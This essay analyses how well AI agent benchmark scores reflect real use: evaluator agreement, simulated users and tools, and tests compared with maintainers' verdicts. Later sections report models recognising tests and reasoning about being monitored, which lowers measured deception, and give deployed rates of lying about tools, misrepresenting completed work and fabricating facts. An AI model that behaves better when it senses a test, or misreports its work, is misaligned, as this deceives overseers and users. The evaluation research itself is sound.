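In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six projects out of 240. The Center for AI Safety later reported 4.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In late July 2026, Scale Labs, the other organisation behind the test, also ranked Fable 5 first with 15.8 percent on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page.

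Some accounts give a slightly higher figure, such as the 16.1 percent that Clark (2026) reported for Fable 5 in *Import AI 464*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure came from only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation finished. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have given 14.6 percent.

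Scale Labs publishes no confidence interval for these rates. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the standard formula would give an interval of roughly 11 to 20 percent for Fable 5. The projects aren't a random sample of all freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that need contact with the client. They also left out most writing jobs, because AI systems could already do many of them.

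The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent reflects higher spending limits and an added review step as well as better models. In 2025, an agent could spend at most $30 per project. By July 2026, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each project could run for up to 24 hours. A second agent also criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The Center for AI Safety says that this loop improves results, but it doesn't give rates for the new models without it. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists the same results from the two organisations' rankings, so it is not an independent check.

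### What RLI's 94.4 percent agreement means

Mazeika and colleagues report that RLI's evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time on whether work was acceptable. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree more often, 95.1 percent of the time (0.025² + 0.975²). This comparison doesn't by itself show that RLI's evaluators did no better than chance.

But that conclusion assumes that the evaluators passed 2.5 percent of the work, which is impossible if they agreed 94.4 percent of the time. Every disagreement involves one pass and one fail, so two evaluators who each pass 2.5 percent of projects can disagree on at most 5 percent, when they never pass the same one. Agreement of 94.4 percent means they disagreed on 5.6 percent, so at least 2.8 percent of the individual verdicts must have been passes.

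The difference has two likely causes. The 2.5 percent is one agent's final rate, after majority votes had overruled lone evaluators who passed a project, and after an audit. The agreement figure appears to come from the preparation of the evaluators. The researchers revised the evaluators' instructions until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85 percent, and the final version achieved 94.4 percent. They don't state how many projects were in the subset or how many of the verdicts on it were passes.

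Kappa depends heavily on that missing pass rate. The table assumes that both evaluators pass the same share of the work.

| Share of verdicts that are passes | Agreement by chance | Kappa if actual agreement is 94.4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 percent | 94.6 percent | −0.03 |
| 5 percent | 90.5 percent | 0.41 |
| 10 percent | 82.0 percent | 0.69 |
| 15.8 percent | 73.4 percent | 0.79 |

The 94.4 percent agreement rate could therefore reflect almost anything from chance to good agreement. Scale Labs still quotes it beside the 2026 results. The same rate on Fable 5's work would be much better evidence of reliability than it was in 2025, but neither organisation has published a new figure.

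The researchers' checks on individual verdicts are more informative. They reviewed all the work that evaluators had passed, which should have removed most false acceptances. Two of them also judged a random sample of 50 projects and found no wrong rejections. From this they calculated, with 95 percent confidence, that wrong rejections made up no more than 5.8 percent of cases.

That limit is more than twice the 2.5 percent automation rate. If evaluators had rejected good work on 5.8 percent of projects, the true rate would have been about 8 percent. The check also doesn't show what share of good work the evaluators reject, because at a 2.5 percent rate, a random sample of 50 projects would contain only one or two acceptable pieces. A better check would concentrate on borderline rejections, such as those where one of the three evaluators voted to accept.

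RLI's evaluators also compared pairs of AI submissions, saying which was closer to acceptable or that the two were equally close. They gave the same answer only 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the three answers at random. In most disagreements, one evaluator preferred a submission and the other judged the two equally close. They preferred opposite submissions in only 5.9 percent of comparisons.

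### A case with as many successes as failures

Agreement is easier to interpret when about half the trials succeed. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine annotators judge 931 trials in which four agents attempted tasks in Android phone apps. The annotators were graduate students at the researchers' institution and experienced Android users. They watched a video of each trial, went through its screenshots and actions step by step, read the agent's reasoning, and marked the trial a success or a failure.

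Two to four annotators judged each trial independently, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4 percent of the time on average. When they disagreed, they discussed the trial and settled on a label. In the final labels, 492 trials, or 52.8 percent, were successes.

At that success rate, two annotators would agree by chance 0.528² + 0.472² = 50.2 percent of the time, so kappa is about 0.77. This is approximate because it uses the final labels instead of each annotator's own pass rate. Even so, the phone study's 88.4 percent is stronger evidence of agreement beyond chance than RLI's 94.4 percent. It also seems fairly typical, since Wang and colleagues quote 89.3 percent agreement on part of the data from an earlier study of web agents.

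Two careful people disagreed on more than one trial in nine, even though these tasks are much easier to judge than a building plan. Most have a definite goal, and the evidence is usually on the screen.

### Why disagreement sets a limit for any judge

Disagreement among experts limits how often any judge can agree with them, and GDPval's 71 percent agreement rate can be used to estimate that limit. If there were no ties, and on every task 82.3 percent of experts preferred one piece of work and 17.7 percent the other, two experts chosen at random would agree 0.823² + 0.177², or about 71 percent, of the time. The best possible judge would always give the majority's verdict and would agree with a randomly chosen expert on about 82 percent of tasks.

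Alternatively, experts might be unanimous on 42 percent of the tasks and evenly split on the other 58 percent. Two experts would again agree on 71 percent of the tasks: all of the first group and half of the second. But a judge could then match a given expert on at most 71 percent, because any verdict on an evenly split task has only a 50 percent chance of matching that expert's.

Any other pattern of opinion that produces 71 percent agreement gives a limit between these two, so even a perfect judge could not reach 85 percent agreement with individual experts on these tasks. The automatic grader's 66 percent should therefore be compared with a limit between 71 and 82 percent, not with 100 percent.

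When most experts lean the same way, a judge can reach higher agreement with the majority of several experts than with a single expert. Adding experts doesn't help if opinion is evenly split, because there is no majority view to find. A developer can check which kind of disagreement there is by having ten or more experts judge a small set of tasks. If the experts split eight to two on most of the tasks, three or five evaluators per task will usually find the majority view.

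An automatic judge can match the final labels more often than annotators agree with one another without being more accurate than a person. In the phone study, the best judge matched the final labels on 90.9 percent of trials, while annotators agreed with one another on 88.4 percent. Suppose that two people judged each trial and that one of them gave way whenever they disagreed. Both would match the final label on the 88.4 percent of trials where they agreed, and one of them would match it on the other 11.6 percent. On average, each person would match it 94.2 percent of the time, more often than the automatic judge did. This comparison favours the annotators somewhat, because their own verdicts helped decide the labels.

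### Whether discussion removes mistakes

Some annotators disagree because one of them overlooked evidence. For example, one might miss the screenshot in which the agent saved the alarm, and once the other points it out, they agree on the right label. Discussion corrects such errors more reliably than a vote between people who have seen different evidence.

Other disputes are about what the task means. If the user asked for a café nearby and the agent chose one 15 minutes' walk away, two evaluators can know all the facts and still disagree. They may settle on a label, but another pair might settle on the opposite one. The final data would show only a pass or fail, not that the verdict depended on which evaluators judged the task.

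This can make a success rate look more certain than it is. Suppose again that two people judged each phone trial, so that 11.6 percent of the trials were in dispute, and that half of the discussions ended in a pass. Counting every disputed trial as a failure would lower the success rate from 52.8 to 47.0 percent, while counting them all as successes would raise it to 58.6 percent. By comparison, the sampling error for 931 independent trials is about 3 points either way. The range from 47 to 59 percent is too wide if most disputes were oversights, but checking that would require the annotators' original verdicts and reasons.

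Discussion also doesn't correct mistakes that every evaluator made, because nobody brings them up. Wang and colleagues compared their labels with the results from AndroidWorld, one of their six source benchmarks, which uses scripts to check the phone's state directly. The two matched on 94.6 percent of AndroidWorld trials, and in the rest either the script or the people were wrong.

Wang and colleagues also found 22 trials on which at least four of five automatic judging methods contradicted the human label, both when they ran on GPT-5-mini and when they ran on a Qwen model. In 17 of these, the judges passed a trial that people had failed. The researchers suggest that the 22 trials are ambiguous. Some of the human labels may also be wrong, and new annotators who had not seen the first verdicts could check them in a few hours.

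## What makes a measured rate realistic

Even if every verdict is correct, an agent's success rate in a test may not hold in actual use. Suppose a booking agent completes 85 percent of its test trials. Real customers may ask for harder things than the test did, such as a trip with three stopovers. They may also leave out their dates or lose patience halfway through. The airline's website may show pop-ups that the test version lacked. The agent may also act differently if something in the test reveals that it is a test. Any of these differences would make 85 percent the wrong figure for the agent's success rate with real customers. A realistic rate therefore needs realistic tasks, a realistic environment, realistic users and an agent that acts as it would in use, and a test can have some of these without the others.

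### Harder tasks on live websites

Xue and colleagues tried to make both the tasks and the websites realistic. Their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection from crowd workers, and found that 47 percent no longer worked or had outdated solutions. They kept 167 tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. A task counts as easy if a person needs at most five steps (83 tasks), medium if it takes six to ten (143) and hard if it takes more (74).

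Two or three people judged each trial from the agent's actions and screenshots. Four of the six agents succeeded on 28 to 31 percent of the tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3 percent and Operator on 61.3 percent. These results were far below what developers had reported on WebVoyager, an earlier test of web agents. Browser Use fell from 89 to 30 percent, and Operator from 87 to 61 percent. But the two benchmarks differ in their tasks, in whether agents may use Google, and in who judges the trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the drop.

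The simple Google-search agent could use Google on both benchmarks, so its results help to isolate the effect of the tasks. Its success rate was 51 percent on WebVoyager and 22 percent on the new tasks, a fall of 29 points (95 percent confidence interval about 16 to 42 points). The agent solved nearly half of the easy new tasks, but only about 18 percent of the medium ones and 3 percent of the hard ones. WebVoyager's tasks therefore seem about as difficult as the easy group. Operator also did nearly as well on the easy tasks (83.1 percent) as on WebVoyager (87 percent), so harder tasks could explain most of the fall in its success rate.

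For Browser Use, judging probably mattered more. Its 89 percent came from WebVoyager's automatic judge, which reads the agent's final answer and often accepts false claims in it. Running on GPT-4o, that judge matched human verdicts on 71.3 percent of Browser Use's trials in the new benchmark. Even if every disagreement had been a false acceptance, Browser Use would have scored only 58.7 percent with this judge. If the original 89 percent came from a similar version of the judge, lenient judging accounts for at most 29 of the 59 points lost, and the tasks and conditions account for the rest.

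The effect of blocking shortcuts is harder to estimate. Xue and colleagues started each agent on a specified website and told it not to use Google, but their comparison doesn't show how the same agents would have done without this rule. The search agent's 22 percent success rate suggests that Google is enough for about a fifth of the tasks, though other agents may have solved many of those on the websites. The rule isolates an agent's skill at navigating websites, but it also makes the test less realistic, because a customer who wants a pair of shoes doesn't mind if the agent finds them through Google.

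The benchmark also leaves out vague requests and websites with strong bot protection. Real users make vague requests and visit such websites, so the same agents might succeed less often in real use than in the test.

All six agents are now old. OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that maintains the benchmark, ranks newer submissions separately by human verdicts and by its automatic judge, WebJudge. It has outsourced the human reviews. Another leaderboard, Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web*, has paused adding new models. In October 2026 its best result was 42.33 percent, from the SeeAct agent running on GPT-5, a model from August 2025. GPT-5 scored 32 percent in different agent software. Princeton HAL doesn't state whether people judged these results, so they can't be safely compared with Operator's 61.3 percent.

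### Work that arrives neatly packaged

Real work is often less tidy than a test task. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, examines GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. The 480 tasks in APEX-Agents cover investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take experts about two hours on average.

In all three benchmarks, the agent receives one fixed request, works alone and hands in one result. It never has to ask what a client wants or revise its work after feedback. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply just the information the agent needs, whereas an employee would have to find it among many files and systems while keeping the company's policies and strategy in mind. APEX-Agents includes irrelevant files. In one task, the agent has to decide whether leaked data counts as personal data under European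 law, and ignore files about another client and about privacy laws elsewhere. But the designers made the tasks harder for AI models, so it is unclear how typical the tasks are of work in the professions.

In February 2026, the best scores were 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index, 30 percent on APEX-Agents and 74 percent on GDPval, counting ties with the professional's work. Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores would not show that AI can do whole jobs. They would expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do with coding agents. Their argument concerns what the tasks leave out, so the later rise in the best Remote Labor Index score to 15.8 percent doesn't weaken it.

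The argument comes from examining the tasks, so it doesn't show how far a success rate would fall if an agent had to work in a real office. It also applies less to freelance work, where clients often supply a self-contained brief. And some unrealistic conditions may make agents look worse than they are. In one set-up for the Remote Labor Index, agents worked on Linux computers that cannot run Photoshop and had to use less capable programs. Other conditions make agents look better. About 5 percent of GDPval's tasks are written as if a past date were the present, so an agent with web access can look up how the energy market developed in early 2025 when the task asks for a forecast.

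### Simulating tools and systems

Developers can't always test an agent on real systems, because it might delete files or leak data. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents mock tools that imitate web browsers, file systems and other software. In one case, a user asks for theatre tickets for "the product leads", and the agent should ask who they are before booking. Mock tools make such a test safe and repeatable, but they may not return the errors and odd results that real software would.

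Williams and colleagues measured how convincing simulated tools can be. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent, and had a language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. A second model then had to pick the real continuation over a simulated one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing. However, the simulator and the judging model both ran on GPT-5.4, so the simulation may still contain faults that GPT-5.4 doesn't detect.

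### Simulated users

Many tests of customer-service agents also simulate the customer. In τ-bench, for example, a language model receives a script such as "return the lamp and exchange the chair" and plays the customer until the conversation ends. This lets developers run thousands of conversations cheaply, but the resulting success rate depends on how closely the simulated customer resembles a real one.

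*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and simulated customers on τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks. The same agent, built on GPT-5.2, served 451 people and 31 simulated users. It succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. An airline that required 75 percent could have approved the agent based on the highest simulated result, even though the agent fell short of that threshold with people.

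Agents succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the customer than when people did. These models tended to give all their details at once, stay polite and cooperate when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite and 1 percent were short, compared with 15.3 and 29 percent for people. An agent with such a customer rarely has to ask for a missing order number or calm anyone down. Four models trained to imitate people or play roles produced success rates below the human figure, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the script, not to greater realism.

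The realism score is a simple average of six measures, each from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour, one compares success rates on easier and harder tasks, and one compares the ratings that people and simulated users give the agent. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulated users can also be poor judges of service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did for being human-like and higher for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower for completing the task.

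An overall success rate can look right even when the simulated user is misleading. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran τ-bench's shop tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five, so the simulated success rate on the 18 chosen tasks averaged 50 percent. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, which seems close. But on the tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. On the tasks where its simulated rate was 60 percent, its rate with people was 39 percent. To stop such errors from cancelling out, the researchers calculate

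calibration error = sum over levels of (share of trials × |rate with people − simulated rate|)

This came to 15.1 percentage points.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers selected them. An agent with a 20 percent chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the agent would probably have completed some of these tasks if the researchers had run more simulations. The selection doesn't explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent. The agent averaged about 68 percent on all the shop tasks, so luck in the selection would, if anything, have made the 60 percent group look harder than it was. But with only three tasks at each level, the size of either gap is uncertain.

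The measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. With human participants, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates for the same two groups were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, although the second group had only 22 people. A developer who reports one rate from one simulated customer would miss these differences.

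In both studies, people followed a script instead of dealing with their own orders. Someone who misreads the script or forgets the second item may cause a failure that a customer with a real order would not. The success rates measured with people are therefore useful for checking simulated users, but may not be realistic themselves.

People can also check a simulated user by reading its conversations. In *VISTA*, Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) built one that can both click through a website and fetch information directly from a database. They compared it with versions that could do only one or the other. Two annotators rated 300 conversations on a scale from 1 to 3. The combined version scored 2.04 for human-likeness with a shopping agent and 2.26 with an education company's support agent, slightly higher than the other versions. The annotators' kappa averaged only 0.45 across three kinds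 of rating, compared with about 0.77 for judging success in the study of phone agents. People seem to agree less on whether a customer is realistic than on whether an agent has completed a task.

In a second test, four annotators read 300 support conversations, 75 of them with real customers, and marked each customer as human, bot or unsure. They were 6.3 percent more likely to mark the combined version as human than the version that could only click, and 18.7 percent more likely than the version that could only fetch data.

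A simulated customer that passes for human can still produce the wrong success rate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't directly estimate success in deployment, but one of their examples shows how a small difference in behaviour can change the result. When the combined version of the simulated customer tried to return an item, it gave only its order number, and the agent wrongly concluded that the order did not exist. The clicking version gave extra account details, so the return went through and the test didn't reveal the fault.

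Telling simulated users to act like people can make them less realistic overall. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some behaviours became more human, but the overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend running the full test with simulated users and having people act as users on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulated result is not a safe basis for choosing an agent.

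### Counting unwanted behaviour

Developers can estimate how often an agent does something unwanted, such as claiming to have run a search it never ran, by having people label a sample of transcripts. The labellers need the whole transcript, because an agent can reach the right outcome after taking a needless risk. Chen and colleagues therefore assess the agent's choices throughout each trial, though they use a language model instead of people.

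A measured rate depends heavily on the choice of sample. One of OpenAI's safety tests consists of real prompts that had caused problems before. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply to 21 percent of the harassment prompts in this test. In ordinary use, its rate of harassment was 63.4 per 100,000 replies, or about 0.06 percent. The test figure is accurate for those prompts, but it would overestimate the rate in ordinary conversations by a factor of more than 300.

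Behaviour this rare is also hard for people to count. If they read 300 randomly chosen transcripts and find no cases, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 percent, or 1,000 per 100,000. An automatic judge can process far more, but even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and the behaviour occurs 35 times in 100,000 replies, it would raise about 100 false alarms and at most 35 correct ones. People would need to check the flagged replies, as well as a sample of the others to estimate how many cases the judge missed.

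### When an agent recognises a test

An agent may also behave better in a test than in use because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 its own transcripts from various tests and from ordinary ChatGPT use, and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in every group of tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of the ordinary conversations. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

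A model that can recognise a test when asked may not reason about being tested while working, or act differently as a result. The researchers therefore also looked for reasoning about how someone would monitor or assess the model. They found it in 62 to 76 percent of trials in two groups of tests for unwanted behaviour, but in only 0.12 percent of ordinary conversations. Such reasoning also seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in these tests than in real conversations. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. If reasoning about a possible test leads a model to avoid deception, its measured rate of deception will be too low.

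Using real conversations removes most of these clues. When GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to conversations from ordinary use, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in actual use.

### Forecasting rates from real use

Williams and colleagues also use real conversations to forecast unwanted behaviour. They forecast GPT-5.4's rates from its replies to users' earlier conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The table compares some of these forecasts with the rates they later observed and with GPT-5.2's rates, all in cases per 100,000 replies.

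| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

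The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted that the rate would triple. But for most behaviours in the table, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate. Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts beat this assumption on 11 and were no better on average. They were more useful when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption on 8 of 11 such behaviours. A developer can't know in advance which rates will change, so the method is useful as a warning. The researchers fixed these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the observed rates.

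To find out why some forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own users' conversations. Any difference from its behaviour in actual use then had to come mainly from the test environment, not from a change in what users asked. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of about 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the public version of ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

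The same automatic judges labelled the forecast and the observed replies. If a judge misses half of all fabricated facts in both sets, the two rates can match even though both are half the true rate. The forecasts also cover only the next reply, so they don't show how a user would react to it. The data exclude business customers, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files, where rates may differ.

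The realistic rate can change over time, even for one model. Unwanted behaviour typically varied more from week to week within a model's release than it did from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation, but a forecast based on several months of old conversations can still be out of date.

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI points out that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that people now use AI differently. WildChat also contains only chat, so outsiders would need public records of agents at work to forecast how an agent will behave when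 it books flights or edits code. They would also have to check separately how well those records predict actual use.

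## Where test scores and human verdicts differ

Fixed tests, such as unit tests for code or a script that inspects a database, can pass work that people would reject and fail work they would accept. Researchers have found both errors in widely used benchmarks by having people judge the same trials.

### Code that passes its tests but fails review

In open-source software, a maintainer decides whether to merge a patch, which means adding a proposed change to the project's official code. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It worked as follows:

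1. METR collected patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.
2. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches on GitHub, the website where they normally review code. Two of them work on the project scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest.
3. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. METR did not reveal which patches came from AI.
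4. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection.

Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR used the other 31 for a separate check and otherwise assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, although their own projects had merged all of them. This figure is the golden baseline. METR treats the shortfall as a sign that reviews are noisy, and it divides each model's acceptance rate by the baseline:

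normalised rate = acceptance rate / golden baseline

If maintainers accept 34 percent of an agent's patches, its normalised rate is 0.34 divided by the human patches' acceptance rate of 0.68, or 50 percent. Normalising doesn't change the test scores, because all the human patches pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the success rate by tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate before normalisation and 24.2 points higher after it (95 percent confidence interval roughly 19 to 30 points). These gaps imply an average success rate of about 58 percent by tests and an average acceptance rate of about 23 percent, which normalisation raises to 33 percent. A looser pass mark, based on how close a patch was to being mergeable, gave a similar gap.

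Part of this gap comes from mistakes in the tests. Some patches that passed didn't fix the reported problem, or fixed it but broke other code, so they were false acceptances even if success only means working code. Maintainers rejected other patches because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The tests weren't designed to measure these qualities, so in these cases the maintainers applied a stricter criterion.

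The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches because many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Claude models.

The normalised gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the pytest gap may partly reflect that person's standards. The choice of judge also greatly affects a model's time horizon, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. METR considers the evidence for a large difference strong, but the exact values are rough because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths.

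It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the normalised acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1 points.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. The agents had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments, and better instructions might prevent many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that their projects normally run on new patches. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study is now about a year old, so the gap may differ for current models.

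METR's *Research Update* describes an earlier, smaller study from August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other open-source projects, and its patches passed the tests 38 percent of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't work properly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, compared with 1.3 hours for the original human work.

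Four patches are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. If half of all such patches were mergeable, all four in a sample would still be unmergeable about 6 percent of the time. The reviewers also had no human patches for comparison, so nobody could tell how strict they were. The later study corrected this with the golden baseline and used actual maintainers. Its results are not directly comparable, because the human patches in its sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

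### Whether to divide by the golden baseline

If maintainers wrongly reject about a third of good patches, an agent's raw acceptance rate is too low, and dividing it by 0.68 corrects it. METR's bonus for reviews that other maintainers considered high quality, for example, might encourage reviewers to look for faults. If the bonus makes them equally strict with patches from agents and from people, the division removes its effect.

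The calculation assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. More generally,

acceptance rate = s × g + (1 − s) × f

where s is the share of patches that deserve acceptance, g is the chance that maintainers accept a good patch, and f is the chance that they accept a bad one. METR's method sets g to 0.68 and f to 0. With an acceptance rate of 23 percent, s is then about 33 percent. If maintainers accept 5 percent of bad patches, s falls to about 28 percent.

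It is unclear whether the correction still works when agents and people fail review for different reasons. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90 percent of the way to being mergeable, so rejections of these patches seem to have been largely about final details. Some of the agents' patches, however, did not fix the bug.

Suppose an agent submits 100 patches and maintainers accept 34. The normalised rate of 50 percent implies that 16 of the 66 rejections were too harsh, which is plausible if most rejections were about style. But if all 66 rejected patches failed to fix the bug, no rejection was too harsh and the correct rate is 34 percent.

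The division can still be right if bad patches fail for different reasons, as long as good patches from agents are as likely to be accepted as good patches from people. That may not be the case. Maintainers may recognise a human patch because it is already part of their project and accept it more readily, which would make the baseline too high and the correction too small. They may also recognise an AI's style and judge the patch more harshly, in which case agents would need a larger correction than people.

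The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on only 47 patches. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 81 percent, so a raw rate of 34 percent could correspond to a normalised rate of 42 to 62 percent. METR's published intervals do not include this uncertainty.

Dividing to normalise the acceptance rate is a reasonable rough correction, but the normalised rate shouldn't replace the raw one. METR could improve the correction by having a second maintainer review the patches that the first rejected for code quality, since those rejections are the most likely to be matters of taste. The tests overstate the acceptance rate by a wide margin with or without the correction.

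### Correct work that fixed tests reject

On web tasks, fixed tests often err in the other direction. For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 transcripts of agents built on four models attempting tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts on web agents judged whether each attempt succeeded, using the screenshots, the agent's actions and its written reasoning, and could open the test websites when the screenshots weren't enough. The researchers then compared the experts' verdicts with the results from each benchmark's own rules.

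On WebArena, whose tasks include shopping, using maps and managing software projects, the success rates were as follows.

| Agent's model | By experts | By rules | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 percent | 30.8 percent | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 percent | 25.6 percent | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 percent | 29.5 percent | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 percent | 18.4 percent | 4.0 |

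One cause is strict answer matching. Suppose a user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine, and the agent replies, "It is Acadia National Park." A strict matching rule fails this reply because it accepts only the park's name on its own. An agent that tends to answer in full sentences would fail more trials this way than one that gives only names, which may explain part of the variation between models.

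Across all five benchmarks, the rules passed only 55.9 percent of the trials that experts considered successful, so their false rejection rate was 44.1 percent. They also passed some failures. Of the trials they passed, experts agreed with 83.8 percent. These two figures determine how far the rules understate success:

rate by rules / rate by experts = 0.559 / 0.838 = 0.67

On average, the rule-based success rate was about two thirds of the rate that experts found. A developer can't correct a rule-based score by multiplying it by 1.5, because the error varies too much between agents. That would raise Qwen's WebArena score to 44 percent, well above the experts' 33 percent, and Claude's to only 46 percent.

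Lù and colleagues stress that even the ranking changes, with Qwen above GPT-4o on WebArena under the rules but below it according to the experts. This reversal is weak evidence because the differences could easily be chance. The percentages correspond to about 78 trials per agent, so Qwen leads by three trials under the rules and GPT-4o leads by seven according to the experts. The gap between Claude's two scores is much harder to dismiss, because experts counted 19 more successes than the rules did in the same 78 trials.

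Cui and colleagues found a similar but smaller problem in OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of OSWorld. Its scripts scored an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as successful on 55.9 percent of 361 tasks. They checked every trial that the scripts had passed and found no mistakes. Two annotators then reviewed the failures. One found 37 trials that should have passed and the other found 35, with 34 in common.

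Counting those 34 trials as successes raises the rate to about 65 percent. The scripts therefore rejected about one in seven successful trials. In one of them, the user wanted Chrome's language changed to Korean. The agent did this with a command instead of the settings menu, but the script accepted only one method.

In another, more debatable case, the user asked for a new column in a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the script checked only column C. The annotators blamed the wording of the task, but a user might reasonably expect the new column to be next to the others. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome, because the corrected labels raised the measured accuracy of their own automatic judge from 83.1 to 92.9 percent. Evaluators from outside the project could check the 34 trials with little effort.

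### Audits of coding benchmarks

Coding tests can also reject correct work. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company created that benchmark in 2024 by selecting 500 of 1,699 problems reviewed from the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers checked each problem for vague instructions, tests that reject correct repairs, and tests that fail for unrelated reasons, such as the version of Python.

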